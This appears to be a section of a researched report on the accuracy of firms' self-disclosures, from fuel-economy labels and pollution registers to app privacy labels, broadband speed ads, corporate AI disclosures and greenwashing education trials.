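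Another screen explained how miles per gallon, the usual American measure, can mislead buyers. Improving from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves about 12 gallons over 1,000 miles, while improving from 22 to 24 saves only about four. Buyers who compare the ratings alone would treat the two improvements as equal.

The second experiment gave similar information to members of an online survey panel who planned to buy a car. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the information before they could continue. Months later, the researchers asked participants in both experiments what they had bought.

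| | Dealerships | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People who entered the experiment | 1,989 | 6,316 |
| Buyers in the final analysis | 375 | 1,489 |
| Largest average gain consistent with the results (miles per gallon) | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| The same limit after reweighting to resemble US new-car buyers | 3.14 | 0.62 |

Neither experiment found a significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars people bought. The limits in the table are the upper ends of 90% confidence intervals. At the same level of confidence, Allcott and Knittel could rule out that the information led more than about 6% of buyers to switch to the more economical of the cars they were considering. Buyers who had done little research or were unsure what they wanted did not respond significantly either.

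Online participants leaned slightly towards more economical cars just after seeing the costs. But they also rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did, perhaps because some learned that the savings were smaller than they had thought.

The experiments lost many participants. Only 22% of dealership customers who completed the first survey answered the follow-up, although the losses were similar in the treatment and control groups. The online survey company also did not assign people strictly at random, which the researchers discovered only when they analysed the data. Adjusting for this made little difference to the results.

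A more important limit is that the control group already had some information. New cars in the United States have carried fuel-economy figures since 1977, so the experiments measured the effect of adding personal advice to a label, not the effect of the label itself. An average effect of zero could also hide better matching, which Davis and Metcalf found, if some buyers moved towards efficient cars and others moved away from them. The results are good evidence that car buyers do not, on average, choose less efficient cars because they lack a clear calculation, but the calculation may still have helped individual buyers.

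### Hyundai and Kia's corrected mileage

Both car experiments treated the official fuel-economy ratings as correct. But the original ratings were too high for many Hyundai and Kia models on sale during the first experiment.

Carmakers in the United States test their own vehicles by a method that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes, and the agency retests a sample. The main tests take place indoors, with the car's wheels turning rollers that have to resist them as the air and the road would. To find the right resistance, engineers take the car up to speed on a track, put it in neutral and record how quickly it slows down. From this they estimate the force on the car as

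F = a + bv + cv²

where v is its speed and a, b and c are constants for that model. If the estimated force is too low, the rollers turn too easily and the car appears to use less fuel than it does on the road.

In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered the mileage ratings of most of their recent models, after owners complained that their cars fell short of the advertised figures and EPA audits found discrepancies. The ratings usually fell by one or two miles per gallon, but one version of the Kia Soul lost six for highway driving. The companies blamed procedural errors in their track tests. The US government later alleged that they had picked favourable results instead of averaging a large number of tests, and had sometimes relied mainly on runs with a tailwind.

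The companies offered to reimburse owners for the extra fuel, plus 15% for the inconvenience. In 2014 they also agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty and to give up emission credits that the government valued at more than $200 million. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem's *Online Appendix to Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* describes the restatement as by far the largest in history and the first to affect many models at once. Ford restated the ratings of six models in 2014.

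The restatement, which affected 1.6 million vehicles, created a natural experiment because it changed the published ratings but not the cars. In *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, Gillingham and colleagues (2021) used the market's short-run response to estimate how much buyers care about fuel costs. They found that buyers treated an extra dollar of future fuel costs, discounted at 4% a year, as equivalent to only 15 to 38 cents of purchase price.

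Suppose a car rated at 30 miles per gallon achieves only 29, and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year for 15 years and pays $3.50 a gallon. The car burns 13.8 more gallons a year than its rating implies, which costs the owner about $48 a year, or roughly $537 in total after discounting. Buyers who learned the truth and took full account of it would pay $537 less for the car. At the estimated rates, they would pay between $80 and $204 less.

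Gillingham and colleagues conclude that buyers are short-sighted about fuel costs. This is compatible with Allcott and Knittel's null result if buyers know roughly what fuel will cost but give little weight to bills that arrive years later. Alternatively, some buyers may never have believed the original ratings, so the correction would have told them little. Any loss of trust in the two companies would instead mean that buyers cared even less about fuel costs, because it would have lowered prices for reasons unrelated to fuel.

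When prices respond only weakly to a claim, a firm gains less by exaggerating and loses less when the truth comes out. In the example, a false extra mile per gallon would let the firm charge at most about $204 more, and a correction would cost it no more than that on each later sale. Reimbursing an owner for the whole 15 years would cost more than $537. On these numbers, having to repay owners deters exaggeration much more than the lower price does, if owners claim the money.

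### The Toxics Release Inventory

A pollution register works through people who may never buy from the firm, such as investors and neighbours. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The EPA publishes the reports for each plant and chemical as the Toxics Release Inventory. The register sets no limit on releases, so any effect depends on how others react. Investors may sell shares because they expect lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation. Neighbours may put pressure on the plant or on local politicians, often after a newspaper has named the area's largest polluter.

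The economist James Hamilton studied investors' reactions in *Pollution as News* (1995), an event study of the first release of the data in June 1989. An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing what happened to a share price with what would normally have happened. In a common version, the abnormal return on a share is

AR = R − (α + βM)

where R is the share's actual return that day, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. Hamilton found that the listed companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day of the release. Journalists were also more likely to write about firms with higher pollution figures.

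The loss was small for a large manufacturer, and other news about heavy industry could have contributed, because every firm's figures came out on the same day. The loss also doesn't necessarily reflect investors' disapproval of the pollution, since those who expect a polluter to face higher costs will pay less for its shares either way.

In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that firms whose share prices fell most when their emissions became public later reduced their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. This fits the idea that managers respond to investors. However, unusually high emissions in one year may fall back anyway, and the firms reported the emissions figures themselves.

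The evidence on how neighbours respond to emissions data is mixed. In *Exercising Property Rights to Pollute* (1999), Hamilton found that plants cut their emissions of airborne carcinogens more where the emissions were expected to cause more cancers, and also where more residents voted. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that Massachusetts house prices barely responded when the data were published. Local political pressure therefore seems a more plausible explanation for the cuts than home buyers consulting the register.

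Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade, but stricter air-pollution law from 1990 probably caused some of that. Some of the reported fall may also not have happened, since the reporting law lets plants estimate their releases and does not require them to install monitors for the purpose. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always coincide with similar falls in measured concentrations. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and businesses outside the register, so some mismatch would occur even if every report were honest.

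Their other test used Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many sets of numbers that span a wide range. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed it, but the plants' own reports for those two chemicals did not. Rounding and crude estimates could produce the same result as deliberate lying, so the test identifies doubtful data without showing intent. It still weakens the case for the register as a way of reducing pollution, because a manager who wants a better headline may find it cheaper to revise an estimate than to change a factory.

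### Two designs for green claims in Europe

Unlike pollution reports and mileage ratings, much green advertising is not specific enough to check. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a 2026 statement from a network of campaign groups, cites European Commission findings that more than half of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded. Nearly half of the 230 environmental labels in use have very weak verification or none.

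One of two remedies the EU has considered is Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, which bans certain kinds of claim. Firms may no longer call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. They may not display a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or was established by a public authority. They also may not describe a product as climate neutral on the basis of carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. Promises about future environmental performance need a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly.

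According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the proposed Green Claims Directive would have required firms to support each explicit claim with recognised scientific evidence and consider the product's whole life cycle. Firms would also have had to state whether the claim covered the entire product or only part of it, and whether an improvement in one respect made another significantly worse. An officially accredited independent body would then have verified the claim before publication. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted a simpler procedure for less complex claims.

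| Claim | Directive 2024/825 | Proposed Green Claims Directive |
|---|---|---|
| "Climate-friendly packaging", with no further support | Banned | No separate remedy needed |
| A firm's own green-leaf logo | Banned without certification or public backing | New private label schemes would also need official approval |
| "Climate neutral" product, based on offsets | Banned | Firms would have to report offsets transparently in any climate claim still allowed |
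| Packaging made entirely with renewable energy | Allowed if true; authorities can ask for evidence later | An accredited body would check the evidence first |

The ban also covers puffery, the vague praise that ordinary deception law mostly permits. To fine a firm, an official only has to show that it used a phrase such as "eco-friendly" without the required support. But a firm can respond by making a precise claim, much as Chile's cereal makers brought their products just below the warning thresholds, and nobody has to check that claim before customers see it. Advance verification would have closed this gap, but it would also have made honest firms prove their claims.

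The precise claims that remain still carry legal risk. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading statements, and authorities can demand evidence for factual ones, but there is no agreed method for producing that evidence. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, pointed out that companies would lose the right to make unfounded claims without gaining a clear way to prove that a claim is true. Two firms could then measure the same environmental benefit differently and both believe they had complied.

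The ban has applied since 27 September 2026. *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) describes it as stricter and more prescriptive than the previous rules. Because it is a directive, national governments have to write it into their own law and enforce it, and the European Environmental Bureau urged them to do so promptly. By early December the ban had applied for about ten weeks, which was too short to judge whether misleading claims had become rarer or purchases had changed. The figures on vague claims and weak labels describe the market before the ban and are useful mainly as a baseline.

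The proposal for advance verification has almost certainly failed. The Commission published it in March 2023, and Parliament backed it a year later by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council began in January 2025. That June the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to withdraw the proposal, citing "overly complex" procedures, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). The trade publication Packaging Gateway reported that the group's negotiators feared for companies' competitiveness, while the Commission objected to extending the rules to around 30 million very small firms. Two days after the letter, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the Council called off the next round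 of talks.

The proposed Green Claims Directive remained officially pending for more than a year. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, then proposed withdrawing bills that had failed to win enough support from Parliament and the Council. Bonini (2026) reports in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* that there are 18 of them. Rainer Trefelik of the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ, 2026) welcomed the directive's inclusion and said it would have meant enormous extra work for retailers. The programme announces the planned withdrawal but does not itself complete it.

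### Information, measurement and verification

Davis and Metcalf's experiment is the clearest case of information having an effect of its own, because both groups saw the same appliances and label design, and only the cost figures differed. The local figures were useful, though, because a standard test had already made the appliances' efficiency comparable, and a buyer in Florida could not have calculated a bill from a label that said only "efficient".

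Correcting Hyundai and Kia's ratings depended even more on measurement. Owners could see that their cars used more fuel than expected, but mileage varies with speed, traffic and weather, so their complaints alone could not show that the ratings were wrong. The EPA could repeat a prescribed test, and its authority to enforce the result led to new labels and repayments.

The Toxics Release Inventory publicized emissions without measuring them comparably. The register imposed no new limits, so the fall in share prices was a response to information. But without more reliable readings, it is impossible to say how much of the later improvement came from lower emissions rather than changes in reporting. If Europe's ban reduces greenwashing, the reduction will be mostly due to the prohibition and the certification behind permitted labels, because the ban mainly removes claims and adds little information.

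Fuel-economy testing also suggests a compromise that participants in the European debate over advance verification largely overlooked. The EPA prescribes the test method, retests a sample of models instead of every model before sale, and makes firms correct their errors. This costs less than checking every model, but leaves some false ratings in place until an audit reveals them.

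## What happens when technology firms must describe their own products?

Unlike carmakers, software makers usually face no set test or inspector. They fill in a form about their own product, and officials rarely look at it unless someone complains. The best evidence on the accuracy of these forms comes from app stores, where researchers can run the product and compare it with its description.

### App privacy labels

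Since December 2020 Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app in its App Store. The developer states which of 32 kinds of data the app collects, from location to health records, and for which of six purposes. Google made a similar "Data Safety" section compulsory for Android apps in July 2022. These are company rules, not laws, but a developer who ignores them cannot publish an app. Both stores rely on the developer's word. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* that they knew of nobody who checked Apple's labels.

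To audit a label, researchers run the app, record the data it handles or sends over the internet, and look for anything the developer did not declare. Koch and colleagues only opened each app and left it alone. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote software that tapped and swiped through each app for three minutes. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran Android apps automatically and tested what happened when a user accepted or refused a request for consent. The newest audit, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that outside software cannot control. The researchers instead used a small Bluetooth device that imitated a mouse to operate each app for 20 minutes.

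| Audit | Apps tested | Apps with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 iPhone apps, opened but not used | At least 276 (16%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps, used for three minutes | 3,423 (67%) |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 Android apps | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps, used for 20 minutes | 188 (58%) |

The percentages differ partly because the audits measured different things. The 16% is a minimum, since many apps send more data once someone starts using them. Xiao and colleagues chose their apps from a pool they had already screened for code that reads sensitive data or for a label that didn't match the privacy policy, so 67% is not the error rate for the whole store. The 58% counts apps with a fault in any of three documents: the label, the full privacy policy, or a technical declaration meant for Apple's reviewers.

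The Android figure needs the most caution, because some of the 81% may have followed Google's rules. Google asks developers to declare data that leaves the phone, but Arkalakis and colleagues detected collection by watching for functions that read sensitive data. They also disagreed with several of Google's exemptions, such as the one for data that a firm processes only briefly, and counted undeclared data as a discrepancy even when an exemption applied. Whether an app followed the rules makes little difference to users, since the label still omits something the app does.

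Automated audits also miss many problems. When four students explored 81 iPhone apps by hand, they found problems in 64. Xiao and colleagues' software found only about 61% of the problems in that test, mainly because it explored each app for a fixed time and to a limited depth. It also could not log in to many apps. About 89% of the problems it reported were real. On balance, the audits probably understate how often Apple's labels are wrong.

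Developers have a motive to leave sensitive data collection off an app's label. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses such collection. Many developers also do not know what their own apps do, because they build them with other companies' code for advertising, payments or usage statistics. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that suppliers of such code had written to help developers complete the label, and 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare this collection. The unravelling argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products, and app developers often do not.

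Developers' ignorance does not explain every inaccurate disclosure. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the Android discrepancies to the apps' own code, although in the Vision Pro audit only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer collected directly.

Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 apps about their audit findings and received ten replies. Two developers agreed to correct or refine their disclosures, and four disputed the findings. One of the four argued that a token used to credit advertisements was not a device identifier. Apple reproduced the results. Even honest firms will make errors when competent people can interpret a classification differently.

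Cautious developers can also make a label useless by declaring too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) found that 11% of the 70 Data Safety forms it examined declared every type of data, or nearly every purpose for most types. Nobody could accuse these firms of hiding anything, but users can't tell from the forms what data the apps actually collect or why.

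Researchers can also compare a firm's statements with each other, which takes less work than running the product. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the labels and privacy policies of 7,770 popular Android games and found conflicts in nearly 53%. A conflict means that at least one of the documents is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison can't show which one, and it misses false claims that appear in both.

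### Advertised broadband speeds

Until 2018 an internet provider in the United Kingdom could advertise "up to" 17 megabits per second if at least 10% of its customers could get that speed. Research for the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-regulator, found that most people expected speeds close to the advertised figure, which many could not get.

CAP and BCAP, the committees that write Britain's advertising codes, therefore changed the standard for advertised broadband speeds. From 23 May 2018, at least half of customers should get the advertised speed between 8 and 10 pm, when networks are busiest, and the advertisement should call it "average".

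Suppose ten customers get peak speeds of 17, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The old rule allowed "up to 17", because one customer in ten gets that speed. The new rule allows at most 11 for the same network, because five of the ten customers get at least that.

The committees also considered a range, such as the speeds that the middle 60% of customers receive. They rejected it because people tend to overestimate where in a range they will fall, and because two numbers are harder to compare on a billboard.

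Advertisements changed quickly. The consumer group Which? found that advertised speeds on the cheapest deals fell by 41% on average, according to ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018). Across all deals from the 12 biggest providers, the fall was 15%. Cheap deals mostly ran over old copper telephone lines, where speed drops with distance from the exchange, so the old rule had let providers overstate these deals' speeds the most. Virgin Media, whose cable network is more consistent, advertised higher speeds than before.

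Real speeds did not change, and the Which? figures do not show whether customers chose better or whether the new averages were correct. ISPreview noticed that several providers quoted the same speeds as competitors, which suggested that some had not used their own data. Many smaller firms kept advertising "up to" speeds. The rule is guidance, so a provider may use another measure if it can justify doing so. The ASA normally asks for that justification only after a complaint.

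However, the communications regulator, Ofcom, independently measured speeds using devices in volunteers' homes. *UK Home Broadband Performance* reported evening averages of 344.0 megabits per second on Virgin Media's 362-megabit service and 298.7 on BT's 300-megabit service. These were the two fastest packages in the report, and their results are little guide to speeds on copper lines. Ofcom later ended the series, announcing in *Home Broadband Performance* that it was looking for other sources of data.

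Providers also changed what they advertised. The new guidance covered download speeds, and ISPreview found that the biggest providers, apart from Virgin Media, no longer mentioned upload speeds on their main product pages. The guidance did not require providers to publish speeds, and Computer Weekly's *Advertised broadband speeds dropping across UK* reported that some had stopped making speed claims altogether. However, ISPreview found that TalkTalk, an example named by Which?, still advertised average speeds.

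Broadband providers and app developers both describe their own products, so self-description alone cannot explain why privacy labels contain so many errors. A provider has to calculate one figure from speeds on its own network, while a developer has to classify dozens of data flows, many of them in code that someone else wrote. But researchers tested the privacy labels against the apps, whereas Which? only recorded that the broadband advertisements had changed. The broadband case is therefore good evidence that a defined measure can remove a misleading claim quickly, but much weaker evidence that the new claim is true.

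### What companies tell investors about AI

Nobody has audited companies' descriptions of their AI on the scale of the privacy labels. Researchers have mostly counted and read what firms write. Listed US companies must describe the most significant risks to their business in an annual report, Form 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot".

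| Share of companies that mention AI | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the report | 13% | 51% |
| In the description of the business | 12% | Nearly 25% |
| In the section on risks | 4% | 43% |

In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 30.4% in 2024, although its sample also grew from 1,007 to 1,828 reports a year.

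Of 385 search matches that the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed, so the true share of companies discussing AI could be higher. They also closely read 495 sentences that mentioned AI in the risk section, and found that 51 were headings or remarks such as "we use AI" rather than warnings.

That closer reading covered 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Most of the risks described were to the company itself, such as new regulation, lawsuits and competitors that adopt AI faster. Many sentences were so general that almost any firm could have written them. Meta, for instance, warned that it could give no assurance that AI would improve its products. A few companies were more specific. A Blackstone infrastructure fund admitted that neither it nor the businesses it owns could fully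 validate how AI systems reach their outputs, or how accurate they are. The researchers did not score the reports for vagueness, so their conclusion that many warnings are generic rests on careful reading rather than measurement.

Companies are likely to be vague because leaving out a serious risk may expose them to a lawsuit, while listing it in general terms does them little harm. The growth from 4% to 43% therefore shows that AI has become a standard topic for the lawyers who draft these reports, but it is poor evidence that investors know more about what any company's AI can do.

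Companies are more positive in reports about particular events. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, studied more than 7,800 filings that mention AI on Form 8-K, which a company submits when something important happens between its regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. The tone alone does not show that they were misleading, because companies often use this form to pass on press releases and results, and some did have good news. But an investor who read only these filings would learn far more about launches than about failures.

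### Comparing AI talk with AI staff

Counting words cannot detect AI washing, because a firm that uses AI heavily and one that only pretends to may write the same sentence. According to The Regulatory Review, Boyuan Li of the University of Florida compared companies' statements with data on their employees to separate actual AI use from rhetoric. Li concluded that AI washing thrives where claims are hard to verify, and called for closer scrutiny of what companies disclose about AI.

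To compare what firms say about AI with what they do, researchers need a measure of each, such as the number of AI statements a firm makes in a year and the share of its staff with AI skills. They then look for firms that talk much more about AI than others with similar staff. Staffing is a useful measure because a firm has to pay its employees but can add "AI" to a presentation for free.

Both measures contain errors. A company can use AI extensively without employing any specialists if it buys the technology. In the 2024 sample of *The AI Risk Observatory*, 55.2% of reports mentioned AI and 14.6% named a supplier, so about a quarter of the companies that discussed AI named an outside source for some of it. Counting staff would make some of these firms seem to be exaggerating their use of AI. It can also overstate a firm's use of AI, because job titles and online profiles can exaggerate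 as easily as annual reports do, and a firm can hire a research team whose work never reaches the product.

When most firms are honest, even a fairly small error rate can mean that most of the firms flagged are innocent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, suppose that 100 exaggerate, and that a staff comparison flags 80 of them but also 15% of the 900 honest ones. Of the 215 companies flagged, 135 (63%) are innocent. Such a method is therefore better for estimating how common AI washing is, after correcting for its errors, than for accusing a particular firm. A regulator could use it to decide which firms to ask for evidence.

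### Disclosure duties in December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to require firms to describe their AI systems. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) surveys the American state laws from the perspective of lawyers who defend companies. The table compares the main ones with the European Union's AI Act and US securities law. "Frontier" developers are those that train the most powerful general models.

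| Rule | Who must disclose what | To whom | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers: technical documentation, guidance for firms that build on the model, summary of training data | Regulators on request, business customers, the public | European Commission, with power to evaluate models and fine developers since August 2026 | In force since August 2025, with longer for older models |
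| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring software | Providers: accuracy levels and how they measured them | Organisations that use the system | Mostly the provider itself, then national authorities | Adopted in 2024; the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the August 2026 start |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers: safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | The public; the state emergency office for incidents | State attorney general can sue | In force since January 2026 |
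| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: sources and content of training data | The public | No designated inspector | In force since January 2026; xAI is challenging it in court |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: safety framework, report on each new model, regular risk summaries, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; state officials for summaries and incidents | New office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general | Adopted; starts 1 January 2027 |
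| US securities law | Listed companies: significant risks and events, including those involving AI | Investors | SEC staff, and courts when investors sue | In force, as a general duty |
| Proposal by Strauss and colleagues | Listed companies: AI incidents, and a yearly section on AI strategy, risks and dependencies | Investors | SEC | Proposed only |

Another California transparency law, SB 942, requires providers of widely used AI systems to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce. This helps people recognise AI-made content but does not help them judge an AI product.

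Few of these duties deal directly with overstated claims. The frontier laws in California and New York concern catastrophic risk, and a company could comply with both while exaggerating how well its model drafts contracts. Training-data summaries are a little more relevant. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend AB 2013, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. A specialist might be able to do that, but few customers could predict a chatbot's error rate from a list of datasets.

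The European accuracy duty is the exception, and the closest thing in AI to a fuel-economy rating. It requires sellers of hiring software to give customers an accuracy figure and name the metric used. But the Act itself does not set one test for all hiring software, so the duty will mainly help customers who know enough to ask how the vendor got its number.

The other weakness is in how claims are checked. Most of these rules let an authority act after it suspects a problem, and none routinely requires an outside body to confirm a performance claim before customers see it. The SEC's enforcement chief says, though, that the agency's lawyers are watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

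### What AI developers disclose voluntarily

Mandates would matter less if competition encouraged openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tests whether it does by scoring developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, which cover how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it has published the required information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and the average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

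The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the apparent drop in 2025 is hard to interpret. The researchers added companies, changed the indicators and made several stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The new companies don't fully explain the decline, because six companies from the previous edition also lost between 2 and 37 points. Companies that wrote their own report for the index scored considerably higher, and in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, which lost the most. Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

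The spread between companies is more informative than the trend. IBM's score of 95 did not put pressure on its rivals, although the unravelling argument predicts that customers will suspect the worst of a company that stays silent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company values it, not on incentives across the industry. Customers may still have some influence, since the three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand documents before they sign a contract. With only 13 companies, though, this pattern could be coincidence.

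The index measures how much a company publishes, so a company could score well while publishing wrong figures. But one of its findings bears on exaggeration. Developers usually report how their models perform on standard tests, but none adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with its training data. A model that has already seen the questions will score higher than it would on new ones, so customers lack the information they most need to interpret the scores.

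### Can a rule keep up with the technology?

Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that general law gives companies too much discretion. A duty to report "significant" risks lets each firm decide what is significant and how to describe it, which produces the generic language that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found. Specific questions would make answers comparable and omissions visible. Opponents reply, in The Regulatory Review's summary, that firms would have to disclose information that changes quickly and is hard to evaluate precisely, which could discourage innovation.

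The privacy labels support part of the objection. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps for over a year and found that developers hardly ever changed a label after choosing it. Apps change often, so many of these labels have probably gone out of date. A yearly statement about an AI model's abilities would be at least as likely to become outdated.

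Strauss and colleagues want disclosure rules that focus on "material impacts – not abstract capabilities". A company would report that an AI system had failed and cost it money, which remains a clear fact however much the technology changes. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on reporting cyberattacks. But after the SEC issued earlier guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, and researchers still disagree about whether their disclosures became more useful. Reports of failures also come too late to help the first customers.

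Another reply is to standardise how performance is measured without regulating the technology itself. The broadband guidance applies equally to copper, cable and fibre because it specifies only which customers are counted and at what time of day. A rule for AI could similarly require firms that advertise an accuracy figure to state the task, test data, date and product version, and to provide a new figure after a major update. This would not make every product comparable, but it would stop a firm from quoting its best result as if it were typical. It would also cost honest firms less than a duty to publish everything, since it would apply only to those that choose to advertise a figure.

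Defined terms already help courts assess companies' statements about their technology. After a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit and dragged a pedestrian in 2023, investors sued both companies over earlier statements about the technology. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a category in an engineering standard for automated driving. In March 2025 the judge let the claims about "Level 4" proceed because the court could check those statements against the standard. The judge dismissed the claims about "fully driverless", reasoning that investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

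Companies can respond by avoiding defined terms. Pao and colleagues advise their clients that plain, non-technical language is the "safer course" in public statements, because it cannot be checked against a definition. A standard that applies only to firms that use its terms therefore gives exaggerators a reason to be vague, just as some broadband providers stopped quoting speeds. A rule would close this gap only if it required firms to disclose such figures, at least for products that can be reliably tested.

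## Can buyers be taught to recognise overstated claims?

Companies can get around a rule that covers only defined terms by making vaguer claims, so buyers still have to judge many claims for themselves. Three kinds of buyer education are meant to help them. General education teaches how a subject such as finance or AI works. Tactic-specific training teaches people to recognise one trick, such as putting a forest photograph on a polluting product. A warning at the moment of purchase teaches little that lasts, but buyers see it while they are deciding.

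### Better judgement or more suspicion

A good lesson reduces people's belief in false claims more than their belief in true ones. Researchers cannot tell whether a lesson does this if they show people only false claims. The table uses invented numbers for buyers who judge 100 false claims and 100 true ones.

| | False claims believed | True claims believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
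| Before any lesson | 60 | 70 | 110 |
| After a lesson that improves judgement | 30 | 65 | 135 |
| After a lesson that spreads suspicion | 30 | 40 | 110 |

Both lessons halve belief in false claims. But the suspicious buyers are right no more often than before, because they have stopped believing 30 true claims as well as 30 false ones. Honest sellers lose 43% of the people who used to believe them, and a true claim is still only ten percentage points more likely to be believed than a false one. After the better lesson the gap is 35 points, which gives firms a stronger reason to tell the truth.

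Buyers are still sensible to distrust every claim in a market where nearly all claims are false, or where trusting one false claim does far more harm than missing a good product.

### Lessons about greenwashing

The Behavioural Insights Team ran one of the larger trials, reported in *Two interventions for mitigating the harms of greenwashing on consumer perceptions* (Dutta-Powell, Rhee and Wodak, 2023). The team randomly divided 2,352 Australian adults into three groups. One group read about two greenwashing tactics: advertising a minor green feature of a polluting business, and shifting responsibility for the climate onto customers. Another group had to pick the advertisement that would best serve a greenwasher's purpose, and then learned why it was misleading. Psychologists call this kind of advance exposure "prebunking". The third group was a control and had no lesson.

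Everyone then rated three fictional energy companies. Two had advertisements that used the tactics, and the third advertised the jobs it was creating. The control group rated the two greenwashing companies' environmental credentials at an average of 4.92 on a seven-point scale. The written lesson lowered this by 0.58 and the prebunking exercise by 0.65, so both groups still leaned slightly towards belief.

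Ratings also fell, though by less, for the company that advertised jobs and made no environmental claim. Because the trial included no genuine green claims, the lessons may simply have made people doubt all such claims, as Dutta-Powell and colleagues acknowledge. They measured opinions immediately after the lesson and did not study purchases.

Fernandes, Segev and Leopold (2020) used deceptive and acceptable versions of real advertisements to test a lesson on ambiguous claims and comparisons without a baseline, such as "20% less plastic". They concluded from five studies that the lesson helped consumers spot deception. Timmons, Whelan and Kelly (2023) report more mixed results in *An experimental test of a greenwashing inoculation intervention*. The lesson made people more confident, but when they had to judge several advertisements, their accuracy improved for nappies and not for other products,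 such as hair conditioner.

In their own experiment, Timmons and colleagues used six unaltered advertisements from real companies, three of which Britain's advertising regulator and independent reports had judged to be greenwashing. They randomly assigned 1,794 adults in Ireland either to read an article about climate change or to take a lesson made up of infographics on three greenwashing tactics and a short quiz with feedback. The typical participant spent about a minute on either one. The table shows the share of participants who placed each advertisement towards the "greenwashing" end of a seven-point scale.

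| Advertisement | Type | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Greenwashed | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Ryanair | Greenwashed | 67.2% | 73.3% |
| Alpro oat milk | Greenwashed | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| KeepCup | Genuine | 38.8% | 54.9% |
| Patagonia | Genuine | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Lush | Genuine | 45.3% | 44.5% |

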